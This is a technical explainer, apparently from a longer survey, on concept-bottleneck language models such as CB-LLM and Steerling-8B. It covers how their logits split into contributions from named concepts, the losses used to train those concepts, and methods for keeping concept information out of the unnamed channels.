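The most likely token is "the", and nearly all of its logit comes from the unknown concepts. This is plausible for a word that occurs in texts on every subject. The choice between "goal" and "market" depends almost entirely on the two named concepts.

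A user now sets "sports" to 0 and "finance" to 1, and leaves the other two rows as they are. The logit of "goal" falls by 1.65, of which 1.2 comes from removing "sports" and 0.45 from adding "finance". The logit of "market" rises by 2.2, of which 0.4 comes from removing "sports", which had been lowering it, and the rest from adding "finance". The new logits are −0.1, 2.3 and 1.9, and the probabilities are 0.05 for "goal", 0.57 for "market" and 0.38 for "the".

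The probability of "the" fell from 0.53 to 0.38 although its logit did not change, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the probability of "market" rose. An edit has a fixed effect on logits, but its effect on probabilities also depends on the other tokens. A user can still predict how the odds between two tokens will change. The odds of "goal" against "the" fall by a factor of e^1.65, or about 5, in any context where the user makes the same change to the two concept values.

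The model can also misjudge the concepts without any edit. Suppose that h is as in the table but the network f reports 0 for "sports" and 1 for "finance". The residual absorbs the difference, so its contributions become 1.75, −2.1 and 0.4. The logits are again 1.55, 0.1 and 1.9, and "goal" is still more than four times as likely as "market". A reader who looked only at the named concepts would expect the model to write about finance, and the unusually large residual would be the only sign of the error.

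The calculation covers one position in a single pass. If the model generates "market", that word becomes part of the context, and the transformer computes new hidden states and concept values for later positions. A user who wants the whole text to be about finance has to repeat the edit at each position. The formula also applies only to edits to the concept layer. When someone adds a concept's vector to the hidden state in an earlier layer, the remaining transformer layers process it first, so its effect on the logits isn't known in advance.

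The concept values come from 32 transformer layers that are no easier to read than those of an ordinary model, so the sum also doesn't explain why "sports" stood at 0.8. The Guide Labs team likewise calls Steerling-8B inherently interpretable with respect to specific questions, such as how much a concept contributed to a logit, and does not claim that people can understand the model as a whole.

### Related designs without this layer

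Several other language models have similar aims or names but no layer of named concepts directly before the output. Backpack models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, come closest. They give each word in the vocabulary several sense vectors, weight these according to the context and add them up before a linear output layer. Their logits therefore also split into exact contributions, but each contribution belongs to a sense of some word in the text, and a person has to work out what that sense is. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes transformers that keep only the k largest entries of the hidden state in certain layers and set the rest to zero. This leaves few enough active units to study one by one, but the units have no names to begin with. *Concept Layers*, by Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), describes a layer of named concepts added inside an existing model. The layer expresses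 an internal vector in terms of concepts selected from an ontology, rebuilds the vector from them and passes it to the next layer. Users can change the concept values there, but the later layers transform the result, so the logits are not a simple sum of concept contributions.

Two designs from 2026 use "concept" in a different sense. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) present ConceptLM, which predicts a code for the next four tokens and adds it to their hidden states. The model learns the codes itself, and they have no names. They are added before or just after the first transformer layer, far from the output, to improve prediction. In *Conceptizer*, Zheng and Shani (2026) define 9,061 concepts, each a set of words that can replace one another in context, such as "safety", "protection" and "security". During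 training, the program divides each token's probability equally among the concepts it belongs to, and an additional loss rewards the model for assigning high probability to the right concept, whichever of its words came next in the text. The concept probabilities are thus calculated from the token probabilities, the reverse of the order in a concept layer. The method adds no parameters and leaves generation unchanged, so the finished model has no concept values for a user to edit.

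## Training concept units together with text generation

The concept layer's arithmetic works just as well when the concept values are meaningless. What ties a unit to its name is a second loss. Alongside the usual loss for predicting tokens, the training program computes a loss for the concepts, then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the two:

L = L_text + λ L_concept

Koh and colleagues trained one version of their x-ray model this way, with the model predicting an arthritis grade instead of text. The weight on the concept loss, λ, is 1 in both CB-LLM and Steerling-8B.

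Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged. In joint training, the concept loss also changes the transformer, so that a small network can read the concepts from the hidden state. The text loss changes the concept units too, because their values feed into the logits. This loss falls whenever the "sports" value carries information that helps predict the next token, even if that information isn't about sport. Much of what follows is about keeping the concepts easy to read from the hidden state while limiting how much unrelated information the concept units carry.

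### Converting Llama 3 into CB-LLM

Sun and colleagues start with a pretrained Llama 3. They keep its transformer, add the concept layer, the unnamed channel and a new output layer, and train all of these together, producing a separate model for each of their four datasets. The project's code page, *CB LLMs*, describes the training as a LoRA fine-tune, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added beside them. To save computing time, the team cut the three larger datasets to 100,000 texts each. The conversion takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.

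The text loss is the standard one for language models, called cross-entropy. For each position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

L_text = −ln p(correct token)

The program averages the loss over all positions and texts. The loss at a position is 0.13 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 88%, and 2.1 if the probability was 12%.

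The concept loss is also a cross-entropy, with classes in place of tokens. The program turns the concept values into probabilities in the same way as logits, then takes the negative logarithm of the one for the correct class y:

L_concept = −ln( e^(c_y) / Σ_i e^(c_i) )

Suppose the model reads a sports article and its four news units have the values 3 for "sport" and 0 for the others. The correct class then gets a probability of 87%, and the loss is 0.14. Values of 5, 2, 2 and 2 would give the same loss, because only the differences between the values matter. A "sport" value of 3 is therefore not a probability or a quantity on a fixed scale. The units also compete, because raising any unit other than the correct one increases the loss.

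A third term, the elastic-net penalty, applies to the weights W that run from the concept units to the tokens:

R(W) = α Σ|w| + (1 − α) ½ Σw²

The first part of the penalty takes the absolute size of every weight, and the second takes its square. Halving a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces its square by very little, so a penalty on squares alone would leave many small weights in place. The absolute part pushes equally hard on weights of any size, so a weight that does little for the predictions ends up near zero. For their text classifier, Sun and colleagues set α to 0.99, so the absolute part makes up almost all of the penalty, and multiplied the whole penalty by 0.0007. They describe the same penalty for the generator but don't repeat the values.

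A sparse final layer is easier to read, because a person can only make sense of the "sport" unit if most of its weights are negligible. In the classifier, with corrected concept labels and either GPT-2 or Gemma 2 as the underlying model, sparsity changed accuracy by at most 0.22 percentage points.

For generation, the penalty encourages the model to bypass the named units, because it applies to their weights but not to those from the unnamed channel. If both routes can raise the logit of "goal" by 1.5, using the unnamed channel adds less to the training loss. Sun and colleagues counter this with an adversarial loss that removes concept information from that channel. The penalty also limits the named units' weights but not their contributions to the logits, since ReLU sets no upper limit on concept values. A value of 30 times a weight of 0.05 adds as much to a logit as a value of 3 times a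 weight of 0.5.

Sun and colleagues first fit their classifier's concept units to the concept scores, then hold the units fixed while they train the final layer, so errors in the class prediction can't change the units. The generator's concept units lack this protection because they learn from both losses throughout training.

### Steerling-8B's two training stages

Guide Labs had no finished model to convert. In its technical report on Steerling-8B, the team argues for training from scratch because fine-tuning has to rearrange existing representations, whereas pretraining can form them around the concepts from the start. This is plausible, but the team's scaling experiments don't test it, because they compare models with and without a concept layer that were all trained from scratch.

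The first stage, pretraining, covered 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 GPUs. The text loss is again a cross-entropy, computed only at the blanked-out positions. The concept loss differs from CB-LLM's because a chunk of text can have several correct concepts at once. Two other losses, for reconstruction and independence, shape what the unnamed part learns.

The second stage, which the team calls mid-training, continued from the final pretraining checkpoint for another 150 billion tokens and corrected several problems. Pretraining had included only slightly more than 100 billion tokens of mathematics and code, so the team made the new mixture about a fifth code and a tenth dedicated mathematics. During pretraining, the team had also raised the average share of blanks from 20% to 80%, on the theory that a model should train on easy examples before hard ones. A small trial had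 slightly favoured this schedule, but in the full run, scores on two knowledge and reasoning benchmarks began to decline at about the point where half the text was blank. For the second stage, the team went back to drawing the share evenly from the whole range. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, fell to zero by the end. The team also inserted four short phases that taught the model to respond to steering.

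For the concept units, the most important difference between the stages is how often the model used its own concept predictions instead of the correct labels.

### From token values to a chunk label

Steerling-8B computes a value for every concept at every token, but Atlas labels only whole chunks. The loss therefore needs a way to turn many token values into one prediction for the chunk. If k_t is the value of one concept at token t, the prediction for the chunk is

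P = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

Reading each k_t as a probability, and treating the tokens as independent, (1 − k_t) is the probability that the concept is absent at token t. The product is the probability that it is absent everywhere, and P is the probability that it occurs at least once. For three tokens with "Dessert" values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7,

P = 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3) = 1 − 0.216 = 0.784

For each named concept, the loss is −ln P if the chunk has the label and −ln(1 − P) if it doesn't. The concept loss is the sum over all 33,732 concepts. If the chunk has the label, these three tokens give a loss of 0.24.

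The formula suits the labels because a single high value is enough to make P high. If "Dessert" is 0.99 on "ice cream" and near zero in the rest of the sentence, P is about 0.99 and the loss is close to zero, so the model isn't penalized for the many tokens unrelated to dessert.

Unfortunately, a high value at one token is not the only way to get there. A typical chunk of web text has about 150 tokens. If "Dessert" has a value of just 0.01 at each of them,

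P = 1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 0.78

The loss is 0.25, nearly the same as in the three-token example, even though no token stands out. For the 256-token chunks used for mathematics and code, the same small value gives a P of 0.92. So the model can match a chunk label without identifying the words that express the concept.

The chunk loss slightly favours uneven values. When a chunk has the label, the loss pushes up each token's score (the number that goes into the sigmoid) in proportion to the token's current value. The token at 0.7 gets seven times the push of the token at 0.1, so early differences tend to grow, though tokens that start with equal values rise together. The text loss may do more to locate the concept, since a high "Dessert" value is most useful where a dessert word is likely to come next. The Guide Labs team expects the model to learn during training which tokens express a concept, but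 the chunk loss doesn't ensure this. Only the steering phases used labels for individual tokens, on a set of about 400 million tokens.

Faint, spread-out values would matter to a user because the finished model keeps only the 32 named concepts with the highest values at each position, and a unit at 0.01 may not be among them. The unit could then satisfy the chunk loss without contributing to any logit.

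In a chunk without the label, the same value of 0.01 at each of 150 tokens gives a loss of 1.5, six times the loss in a chunk with the label. To bring P down to 1%, the values have to average about 0.00007. A unit can therefore be imprecise about where in a chunk its concept occurs, but its values must stay close to zero in chunks without the label, which are the great majority.

A drawback of this strictness is that the loss treats unlabelled concepts as absent, even though Guide Labs calls them unknown. When a label is missing, the term −ln(1 − P) pushes the concept's value down at every token. In the chunk about eating ice cream in Rome, the model learns to keep its tourism unit low, whatever the reason for the missing label. CB-pLM avoids this problem because its training ignores missing annotations.

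### Why the model trains on correct labels first

When pretraining begins, the networks that compute the concept values have random weights, and the values have nothing to do with the text. An output layer that had to work with them would learn to disregard the named concepts, or the text loss would find some other use for them. Teacher forcing avoids this by giving the rest of the model the correct labels in place of its own guesses. With probability α, the training program replaces the predicted named part k̂ with

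k̂_true = Σ_i y_i K_i

where y_i is 1 if the chunk has the label for concept i and 0 if it doesn't. For the sentence about the shopping trip and the ice cream shop, this is the sum of the vectors for "Female", "Shopping" and "Dessert". The labels don't distinguish between tokens, so the sum is the same at every position in the chunk.

Teacher forcing also limits leakage. Without it, training might set "Dessert" to 0.6 in stories about men and 0.8 in stories about women, because the difference helps the model predict pronouns. With teacher forcing, the labels set the value to exactly 1 in both, and the text loss cannot change it. The text loss can still adjust the vector K_i, but only to fit what the chunks with that label have in common.

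In Koh and colleagues' separately trained models, the second network learned only from true concepts. But a user's prompt has no Atlas labels, so the output layer has to work with predictions, which are less clear-cut. "Dessert" might be 0.6 at one token and 0.05 at the next, and the model will sometimes miss a concept or report one that isn't there. A model trained only on zeros and ones would not have learned to handle such errors. In the bird experiment, the separately trained version made more mistakes than the jointly trained one.

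Steerling-8B therefore moves from labels to predictions by degrees:

| Part of training | Probability of using the correct labels |
|---|---|
| First 15% of pretraining | 1.0 |
| 15% to 50% of pretraining | falls from 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Second half of pretraining | 0.5 |
| Mid-training (150 billion tokens) | falls from 0.5 to 0 |

By the end, every concept value that reaches the output layer is the model's own prediction, as it will be in use.

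The unknown concepts have no labels, but the program can calculate their target sum by subtracting the labelled part from the hidden state, h − k̂_true. It substitutes this for the predicted unknown part on a slower schedule, which reaches 0.5 only at the end of pretraining and then drops to 0. When both substitutions apply, the two parts add up to exactly h, so in the earliest phase of training the untrained concept networks can't disturb the text prediction, and the transformer learns much as an ordinary language model would.

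### What happens without the floor

The Guide Labs team tested whether the probability of using the correct labels needs to stop falling at 0.5 during pretraining. They trained two versions of a model with about a billion parameters (1.5 billion by their more detailed count) on roughly 30 billion tokens. The probability levelled off at 0.5 in one version and fell to 0 in the other.

The concepts were compared by having a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well each sampled concept's name and description matched the tokens whose logits the concept's vector K_i raises most. A score of 5 means that the tokens clearly represent the named concept. For "Dessert", a list with "cake", "cream" and "chocolate" would presumably score well, unlike a list of punctuation marks.

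The version with the floor climbed to about 3.7, while the version without it stalled near 2.6 early in training and stayed there. The two were indistinguishable on validation loss and on both benchmarks the team tracked, so someone watching only these usual measures would not have noticed that the concepts in the version without the floor largely no longer matched their names.

No pretraining loss directly rewards a match between a concept's vector and particular words. The match develops because the text loss adjusts the vector while the concept's value is present, and using labels makes this happen in the right chunks. The result therefore fits the team's account of teacher forcing well, but it doesn't measure leakage directly. The score depends on which tokens a vector favours, and a "Dessert" unit could favour all the right words and still vary with the sex of the characters. The team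 also tried only two floors, so 0.5 may not be the best value. The equivalent test for the unknown concepts found only small differences, slightly in favour of 0.5.

The match held up through mid-training, even though the model no longer has any labels at that stage. Steerling-8B scored 3.73 before mid-training and 3.77 after it. The steering phases may have helped, since one of their losses pushes concepts towards matching words. But the smaller models in the team's scaling study also switched to their own predictions at the end of training, and their scores hardly changed either. The labels seem to matter most while the vectors are taking shape. By the second stage, the vectors have settled, and the falling learning rate increasingly limits how much they can change.

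### How accurately the units detect their concepts

CB-LLM's accuracy is easy to measure because each text has one correct class. Sun and colleagues ran the trained models on test texts and counted how often the most active unit was the one for the correct class. For comparison, they fine-tuned an ordinary Llama 3 to classify the same texts directly.

| Dataset | Classes | CB-LLM | Fine-tuned Llama 3 |
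|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 96.38% | 96.92% |
| Yelp Polarity | 2 | 98.55% | 98.51% |
| AG News | 4 | 94.39% | 94.93% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 99.24% | 99.19% |

The differences are at most about half a percentage point, and they go in both directions. Starting from Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) or Mistral (7 billion) gave similar results, with a largest gap of 0.94 points. So the units detect these classes about as well as a model dedicated to classification. However, the classes are broad, and the test texts come from the same datasets as the training texts.

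For Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs team reports a concept loss of 0.002 on held-out text, both before and after mid-training. This figure is hard to interpret. The team's formula adds up the loss over all named concepts, but a total of 0.002 would mean almost perfect agreement with noisy labels. The figure is much more likely to be an average over the 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. The annotator assigned about eight labels per chunk in its own held-out test. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would have an average loss of about 0.0022, which also rounds to 0.002.

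The concept loss is more useful for comparing models that learned from the same labels. In the scaling study, it fell from nearly 0.003 towards 0.002 as the team used more computing power for training. But we can't tell from the loss which concepts a model gets wrong, or whether the errors are missed concepts or false alarms.

A better guide is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen chunk with a label scores higher than a randomly chosen chunk without it. A program that ignored the text would get 50%. Guide Labs reported 96.2% for Steerling-8B on held-out text, so the units do respond to what the text is about. But rare concepts can still produce many false alarms. With an AUC of 96.2%, if 10,000 chunks lack the "Dessert" label, an average of 380 of them would outscore a random chunk that has it. Some of those 380 may well be about dessert, because the annotator misses concepts.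 Both the AUC and the concept loss measure agreement with the annotator's labels, not with a human reader.

A unit that accurately detects its concept doesn't necessarily affect the generated text. When Sun and colleagues trained CB-LLM without its adversarial loss, detection accuracy stayed between 94.2% and 99.3%, but setting a unit to a high value changed the text far less reliably.

*The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) reports an even wider gap between training measures and control. Bing and Shao built a related generator that uses 32 numbers to represent each attribute of a restaurant review, such as sentiment or cuisine. As in CB-LLM, they trained it on a text loss and a concept loss together, and all the training measures looked good throughout. To request a review with certain attributes, they searched for numbers that the model's own concept classifiers would assign to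 those attributes. The search succeeded, but the generated reviews had the requested attributes only 41% to 47% of the time, where chance is 42.5%. The same trained models reached 55% to 76% when a small network instead supplied numbers typical of real reviews with those attributes.

Bing and Shao traced the failure to the numbers the search found, which were three to seven times as far from those of real reviews as the numbers that worked. The concept loss had taught the classifiers to recognize attributes in the numbers that real text produces, but it had not taught the generator what to write from numbers unlike any in training. No measurement on real text could have revealed this problem.

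## Keeping concept information out of the unnamed channels

When an unnamed channel also carries information about a named concept, the output layer can use that channel instead of the concept's own unit. For example, if an unnamed unit in CB-LLM's news model supplies everything that sport adds to the logit of "goal", setting the "sport" unit to zero does not change that logit, even though the "sport" unit still recognizes every sports article.

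Neither the text loss nor the concept loss prevents the unnamed channel from carrying information that the named units already carry. All three models are therefore trained with additional losses that discourage this duplication.

### CB-LLM's adversarial classifier

During training, Sun and colleagues attach a small linear classifier to the unsupervised layer. It receives the layer's output z and tries to tell which class the text belongs to. The detection loss trains the classifier to get this right:

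L_d = −ln p_y

where p_y is the probability that it gives to the correct class y. This loss updates only the classifier's own weights. A second loss, the negative entropy, trains the model to defeat the classifier:

L_e = Σ_k p_k ln p_k

The sum is over all classes and is lowest when they are equally probable. This loss updates the unsupervised layer and the transformer below it, but not the classifier.

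If the classifier is given a sports article and assigns 97% to "sport" and 1% to each of the other three news classes, L_d is 0.03 and L_e is −0.17. If it assigns 25% to every class, L_d is 1.39 and L_e is −1.39. The classifier's weights therefore move towards the confident answer, while the unsupervised layer moves towards outputs for which the classifier rates every class as equally likely. Sun and colleagues add both losses to the text loss, the concept loss and the sparsity penalty, train all the parts at the same time, and discard the classifier afterwards.

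Training the layer to make the classifier wrong, rather than uncertain, would not work as well. The layer could make sports articles look like business articles and vice versa. The classifier would then be wrong every time, but z would still separate the classes perfectly.

The text loss works against the adversary, since knowing the topic helps predict the next word. The concept loss also requires the transformer to keep the topic readable in the hidden state h. These demands are compatible as long as the unsupervised layer ignores the directions in h that the concept units use to read the topic. The output layer then has to get the topic from the concept units, which is the purpose of the method. On DBpedia, which has 14 classes, the steerability score was 0.76 with the adversary and 0.21 without it.

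### What a linear classifier misses

A linear classifier can only add up weighted entries of z, so the layer can still encode the topic in a way that no weighted sum reveals. Suppose z has two entries, each either 1 or −1, which are equal in sports articles and different in business articles. Any weights that raise the score for "sport" at (1, 1) lower it by the same amount at (−1, −1), so the classifier can do no better than assign 50% to each class. Multiplying the two entries would identify the topic every time, because the product is 1 for sports and −1 for business.

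CB-LLM's output layer is linear too, which might seem to make such a code useless for generating text. But it chooses among many tokens, and different tokens can respond to different combinations. Let the weights from z be (2, 2) for "goal", (−2, −2) for "match", (2, −2) for "market" and (−2, 2) for "shares":

| z | Kind of article | goal | match | market | shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Sport | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
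| (−1, −1) | Sport | −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | Business | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| (−1, 1) | Business | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |

In every row, a word that fits the topic gets a probability of about 96%. So the unnamed channel produces sports vocabulary in sports articles without input from the "sport" unit, even though the classifier detects no concept information in that channel.

If the method leaves no linear classifier able to beat guessing, the average of z must be the same in every class. The unnamed channel then can't raise the logit of "goal" in sports articles on average, as the table also shows. However, training uses only one classifier, which is itself still learning. The layer may change faster than that classifier can adapt, so a new linear classifier trained on the finished model could still recover the topic.

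### Perpendicular vectors in CB-pLM

CB-pLM uses the approach of the earlier image models, which compares the directions of the named and unnamed vectors. For each protein, Ismail and colleagues calculate

L_orth = average over positions i of |cos(z, h̃_i)|

and add up the results for all proteins in the batch. Here z is the list of all 718 concept vectors laid end to end, and h̃_i is the unnamed vector at position i. The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

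The loss is meant to stop the unnamed vector from being a mere transformation of the named concepts, but perpendicular vectors can contain the same information. If the named vector is (c, 0) and the unnamed vector is (0, c), their cosine is zero for every value of c, yet either vector determines the other. The output layer has separate weights for the two vectors, so it can read c from the unnamed vector just as easily as from the named one. The loss can also penalize vectors that share no information, if both point in roughly the same direction in every protein.

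Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that the loss encourages separation but does not guarantee it, and that better methods are needed. To prevent leakage, they also train the output layer on the true concept values instead of the predicted ones. This keeps the text loss from training the model to encode extra information in the concept values. Concept information can still reach the output through the unnamed vector, because that vector comes from hidden states that contain all the transformer's information about the protein.

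### Steerling-8B's reconstruction loss

The unnamed part of Steerling-8B has to represent what the named concepts miss and avoid repeating what they already represent. Guide Labs trains it with a separate loss for each requirement.

The reconstruction loss gives the unknown concepts a target, which is the hidden state minus the vectors of the labelled concepts:

L_rec = average over blank positions of ‖û − (h − k̂_true)‖²

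If h is (3, 1) and the labelled concepts add up to (1, 0), the target is (2, 1). An unknown part of (2, 0.5) would have a loss of 0.25. If the loss were zero, the residual would contain only the difference between the labelled concepts and the model's predictions of them.

Training uses this loss to update only the small network and the vectors that produce û. If the loss could also change the hidden state h, the transformer could reduce the loss by dropping everything from h except the labelled concepts, and the model would lose much of what it needs to write fluent text.

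Errors in the labels carry over to the target. Suppose the annotator missed the tourism label on the chunk about eating ice cream in Rome. The program then doesn't subtract the tourism vector, so any tourism information in h stays in the target, and the loss trains the unknown concepts to encode it even though tourism is already a named concept.

Labelling whole chunks also means the program may subtract a concept at tokens that don't express it. In the sentence about the ice cream shop, it subtracts the full "Dessert" vector at every token, including "shopping". If h contains nothing about dessert at that token, the target contains minus one "Dessert" vector, and the unknown part learns to cancel a concept that should not have been subtracted. Its target therefore depends on the named labels from the start.

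### The independence loss

The independence loss is meant to remove this kind of overlap. For a batch of B tokens, the program collects the named parts k̂ in a table Φ and the unknown parts û in a table Ψ, and subtracts each column's average. With d = 4,096 entries per vector, the loss is

L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d² (B − 1))

The product ΨᵀΦ has about 16.8 million entries, one for each pairing of an entry in û with an entry in k̂. Each is proportional to the pair's covariance across the batch, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The loss sums the squares of all the entries.

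Suppose an entry of k̂ is 1, 1, 0, 0 for four tokens, the first two of which are about sport. If an entry of û is 2, 2, 0, 0, it rises and falls with the named entry, and the loss penalizes it. If it is 2, 0, 2, 0, the covariance is zero, and the entry carries no information about sport. But the covariance is also zero if the entry is 3, −3, 0, 0, even though any nonzero value now reveals that the token is about sport. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) also points out that measures of this type don't capture every form of nonlinear dependence.

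The Guide Labs team took the covariance penalty from *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model built to predict how a cell would look under different conditions. The penalty replaced the cosine loss in that model because covariance, unlike cosine, can be computed between vectors of different lengths. It also catches the rotated copy that the cosine misses, since it compares every entry of one vector with every entry of the other.

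A model can lower the covariance by shrinking the unknown part, û. Halving û reduces the loss to a quarter without making û less informative. In Steerling-8B, the reconstruction loss discourages this by keeping û close to its target.

The independence loss also treats k̂ as fixed and changes only the unknown part. If it could change the named part, training might weaken the concept units or turn their vectors away from the words they should make more likely.

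Linear independence ensures that the named and unknown contributions to any logit are uncorrelated. This is not enough for control, because a linear output layer can still use a nonlinear code to choose words, as the example with "goal" and "match" shows. The Guide Labs team argues that linear independence is exactly what concept attribution needs, because the output layer is linear. But the contributions add up exactly to the logit whether or not they are correlated.

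### Residual dropout

The information that the independence loss removes from û moves into the residual ε, through which it still reaches the output layer.

Residual dropout randomly removes part of the residual during training, which makes this route less reliable. It does not favour named concepts over unknown ones, however, so sports information pushed out of the residual may end up in û. The residual's share of the logit contributions fell from 14.9% to 12.4% during mid-training, but this figure doesn't show how much of the difference went to named concepts.

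### A test of the covariance penalty

*When Covariance Is Not Enough* (Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a purely linear penalty can miss, using simulated cells and the same kind of cell model as Andersson and colleagues. The researchers simulated 240,000 cells from 150 donors and trained the model with named concepts for cell type and tissue of origin, leaving the unnamed part to carry the donor's individual characteristics. For 20 donors held out of training, they switched the tissue concept to "ileum", the last part of the small intestine, and compared the edited cells with the donor's real ileum cells. They scored the result as a ratio, where a value below 1 meant that the edited cells were closer to that donor's cells than ileum cells in general were.

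When the tissue changed average gene activity by the same amount in every donor, the covariance penalty worked well, with ratios between 0.06 and 0.09. The researchers then changed the simulation so that the ileum tripled each donor's individual pattern but left the average over all donors unchanged, a dependence that covariance can't detect. They also tried a kernel penalty, which compares the two parts through nonlinear functions and so can detect a link between the tissue and the size of a donor's pattern.

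| Penalty | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Kernel | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.21 | 2.16 |

The covariance penalty alone failed at every strength, because the edits moved the cells towards a generic ileum cell and lost the donor's individual characteristics. Adding the kernel penalty solved the problem at moderate strength, but at strength 5 the combination produced cells unlike any real ones, even in the simpler simulation.

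The results on real cells from patients with inflammatory bowel disease were similar. With the covariance penalty alone, the ratio was 0.95 or 0.96, and switching the concept hardly changed the model's output at the lower of two strengths. With both penalties, the ratio was 0.41.

This experiment used data from cells rather than text, and the cell model turns its concepts into an output through several nonlinear layers. Steerling-8B has only a linear layer at that point, so it can make less use of a nonlinear code. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how much hidden dependence Steerling-8B has, but it shows that a model can satisfy a covariance penalty and still respond badly to edits.

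### The late rise in dependence

In Steerling-8B, even linear dependence grew late in pretraining, although the penalty was applied throughout. The independence loss stayed near zero for the first two thirds, then rose sharply and peaked at about 2.7. The Guide Labs team expected some of the problems it saw during the run to resolve as the training schedules settled, and continued to the planned 1.2 trillion tokens.

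The team later compared the rise with those schedules. By the start of the last third, the average share of blanks had reached about 60% and was still rising toward 80%, so the model had little text to infer the concepts from. Teacher forcing had also decreased, so the output layer relied more on the model's own predictions. The team concluded that, with less context and less supervision, the named and unknown parts came to represent overlapping information.

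This is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the timing. The team's small trial models had not shown the effect, and the team did no further runs that changed one schedule at a time. The probability of using the correct labels had already fallen to its minimum of 0.5 halfway through the run, about 200 billion tokens before the rise, so that change can't explain the timing by itself. The concepts' share of the logit contributions was also growing during the same period. If k̂ and û were getting larger, the loss would have risen even if their correlation stayed the same.

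For mid-training, the team split the penalty into two terms:

L_indep(û, k̂) + L_indep(ε, k̂)

During pretraining, teacher forcing often replaced û with its target, h − k̂_true, so the penalty also applied to information coming directly from the transformer. Once the model always used its own û, nothing discouraged the residual from duplicating the named concepts. The second term was meant to fix this, and each term has half the original weight.

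The measure fell from 1.907 at the end of pretraining to 1.546 after mid-training, a drop of 19%. The team credits the two-term penalty, but the evidence for this is weak because the measure covers only û and k̂, and the penalty on that pair was half as strong as before. The team also changed the masking, tripled the residual dropout, limited the model to its top concepts at each position and let the learning rate fall to zero. In the scaling study, a final training phase with several of these changes reduced the measure by a factor of 3 to 10, from a range of 30 to 80 to a range of 5 to 20. The team attributed that drop to the limit on active concepts and the switch to the model's own predictions. However, teacher forcing fell to zero during mid-training, which should have increased the dependence if the team's explanation of the late rise is right. Either the other changes outweighed this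 effect, or the drop in teacher forcing mattered less than the masking.

It is also unclear what a 19% drop means for the amount of shared information. The kernel measure is zero only if two variables are fully independent, but *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that two pairs of variables can have the same value above zero while sharing different amounts of information. Steerling-8B's linear version is weaker, since even a value of zero would not rule out nonlinear dependence.

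### From four concepts to thousands

The table shows what each method would achieve if it worked perfectly, and what it requires of the labels.

| Method | What perfect training would ensure | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial classifier (CB-LLM) | No linear classifier can read the class from the unnamed channel | The correct class of every text |
| Orthogonality loss (CB-pLM) | Named and unnamed vectors are perpendicular | None beyond those for the concept units |
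| Reconstruction loss (Steerling-8B) | The residual contains only errors in the named concepts | All the concepts present at each token |
| Independence loss (Steerling-8B) | No entry of the unknown part is correlated with any entry of the named part | None beyond those for the concept units |
| Residual dropout (Steerling-8B) | No particular separation | None |

CB-LLM's method comes closest to testing for the information that matters, but it would need changes to handle the Atlas vocabulary. Its classifier chooses one class per text, whereas a chunk can have several Atlas labels, so the classifier would need to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each concept. With about eight labels per chunk, the average Atlas concept applies to roughly one chunk in 4,000, so the goal should be for a classifier with no information about a chunk to give that concept a probability of 0.025% rather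 than 50%.

The classifier would be a practical size, at about 138 million weights for hidden states of Steerling-8B's size. The greater difficulty is the number of directions of the hidden state that the unsupervised layer would have to discard. If the layer is a linear map, it has to discard at most three to make the averages of four classes equal, but doing the same for 33,732 concepts could remove all 4,096 and leave the channel empty.

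Because the orthogonality and independence losses compare whole vectors, adding concepts requires no extra computation, except for the longer vector in CB-pLM. But this also makes the losses less sensitive to any single concept. In CB-pLM, each concept supplies only 2 of the 1,436 numbers in the named vector. In Steerling-8B, the loss does almost nothing to keep rare concepts out of the unknown part. If the unknown part contains an exact copy of a concept, the covariance is about 1,000 times smaller when the concept is present at one token in 4,000 than when it is present at half of all tokens. The penalty squares the covariance, so it is about a million times smaller. Training could therefore leave thousands of copies of rare concepts in place with almost no increase in the penalty.

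A longer list of named concepts also makes complete separation less realistic. Even with four news topics, the unnamed channel has to keep a footballer's name consistent, and that name reveals the topic. Atlas has concepts as general as "Second-Person Address", so the unnamed channel can't help choose the word "you" without carrying information that belongs to a named unit.

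## Explaining generated text through its concepts

A concept attribution is the part of a token's logit that one concept contributed. In Steerling-8B, this is the concept's value at that position times its fixed effect on the token, and CB-LLM and CB-pLM allow the same calculation with their own weights. Readers usually want an explanation for a phrase or a sentence rather than for a single token, so the Guide Labs team, in its technical report on Steerling-8B, adds up each concept's contributions over a chunk:

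Γ_i = Σ_t k_i,t (K_i · W_y(t))

Here k_i,t is the value of concept i at position t, and y(t) is the token that the model produced there. Suppose a concept for risk has the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 as the model produces "spread", "risks" and an exclamation mark, and one unit of the concept changes their logits by 0.1, 0.8 and −0.1. The contributions are 0.02, 0.72 and −0.01, which add up to 0.73. Nearly all of this comes from "risks", which can't be seen from the total alone.

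### The savings question

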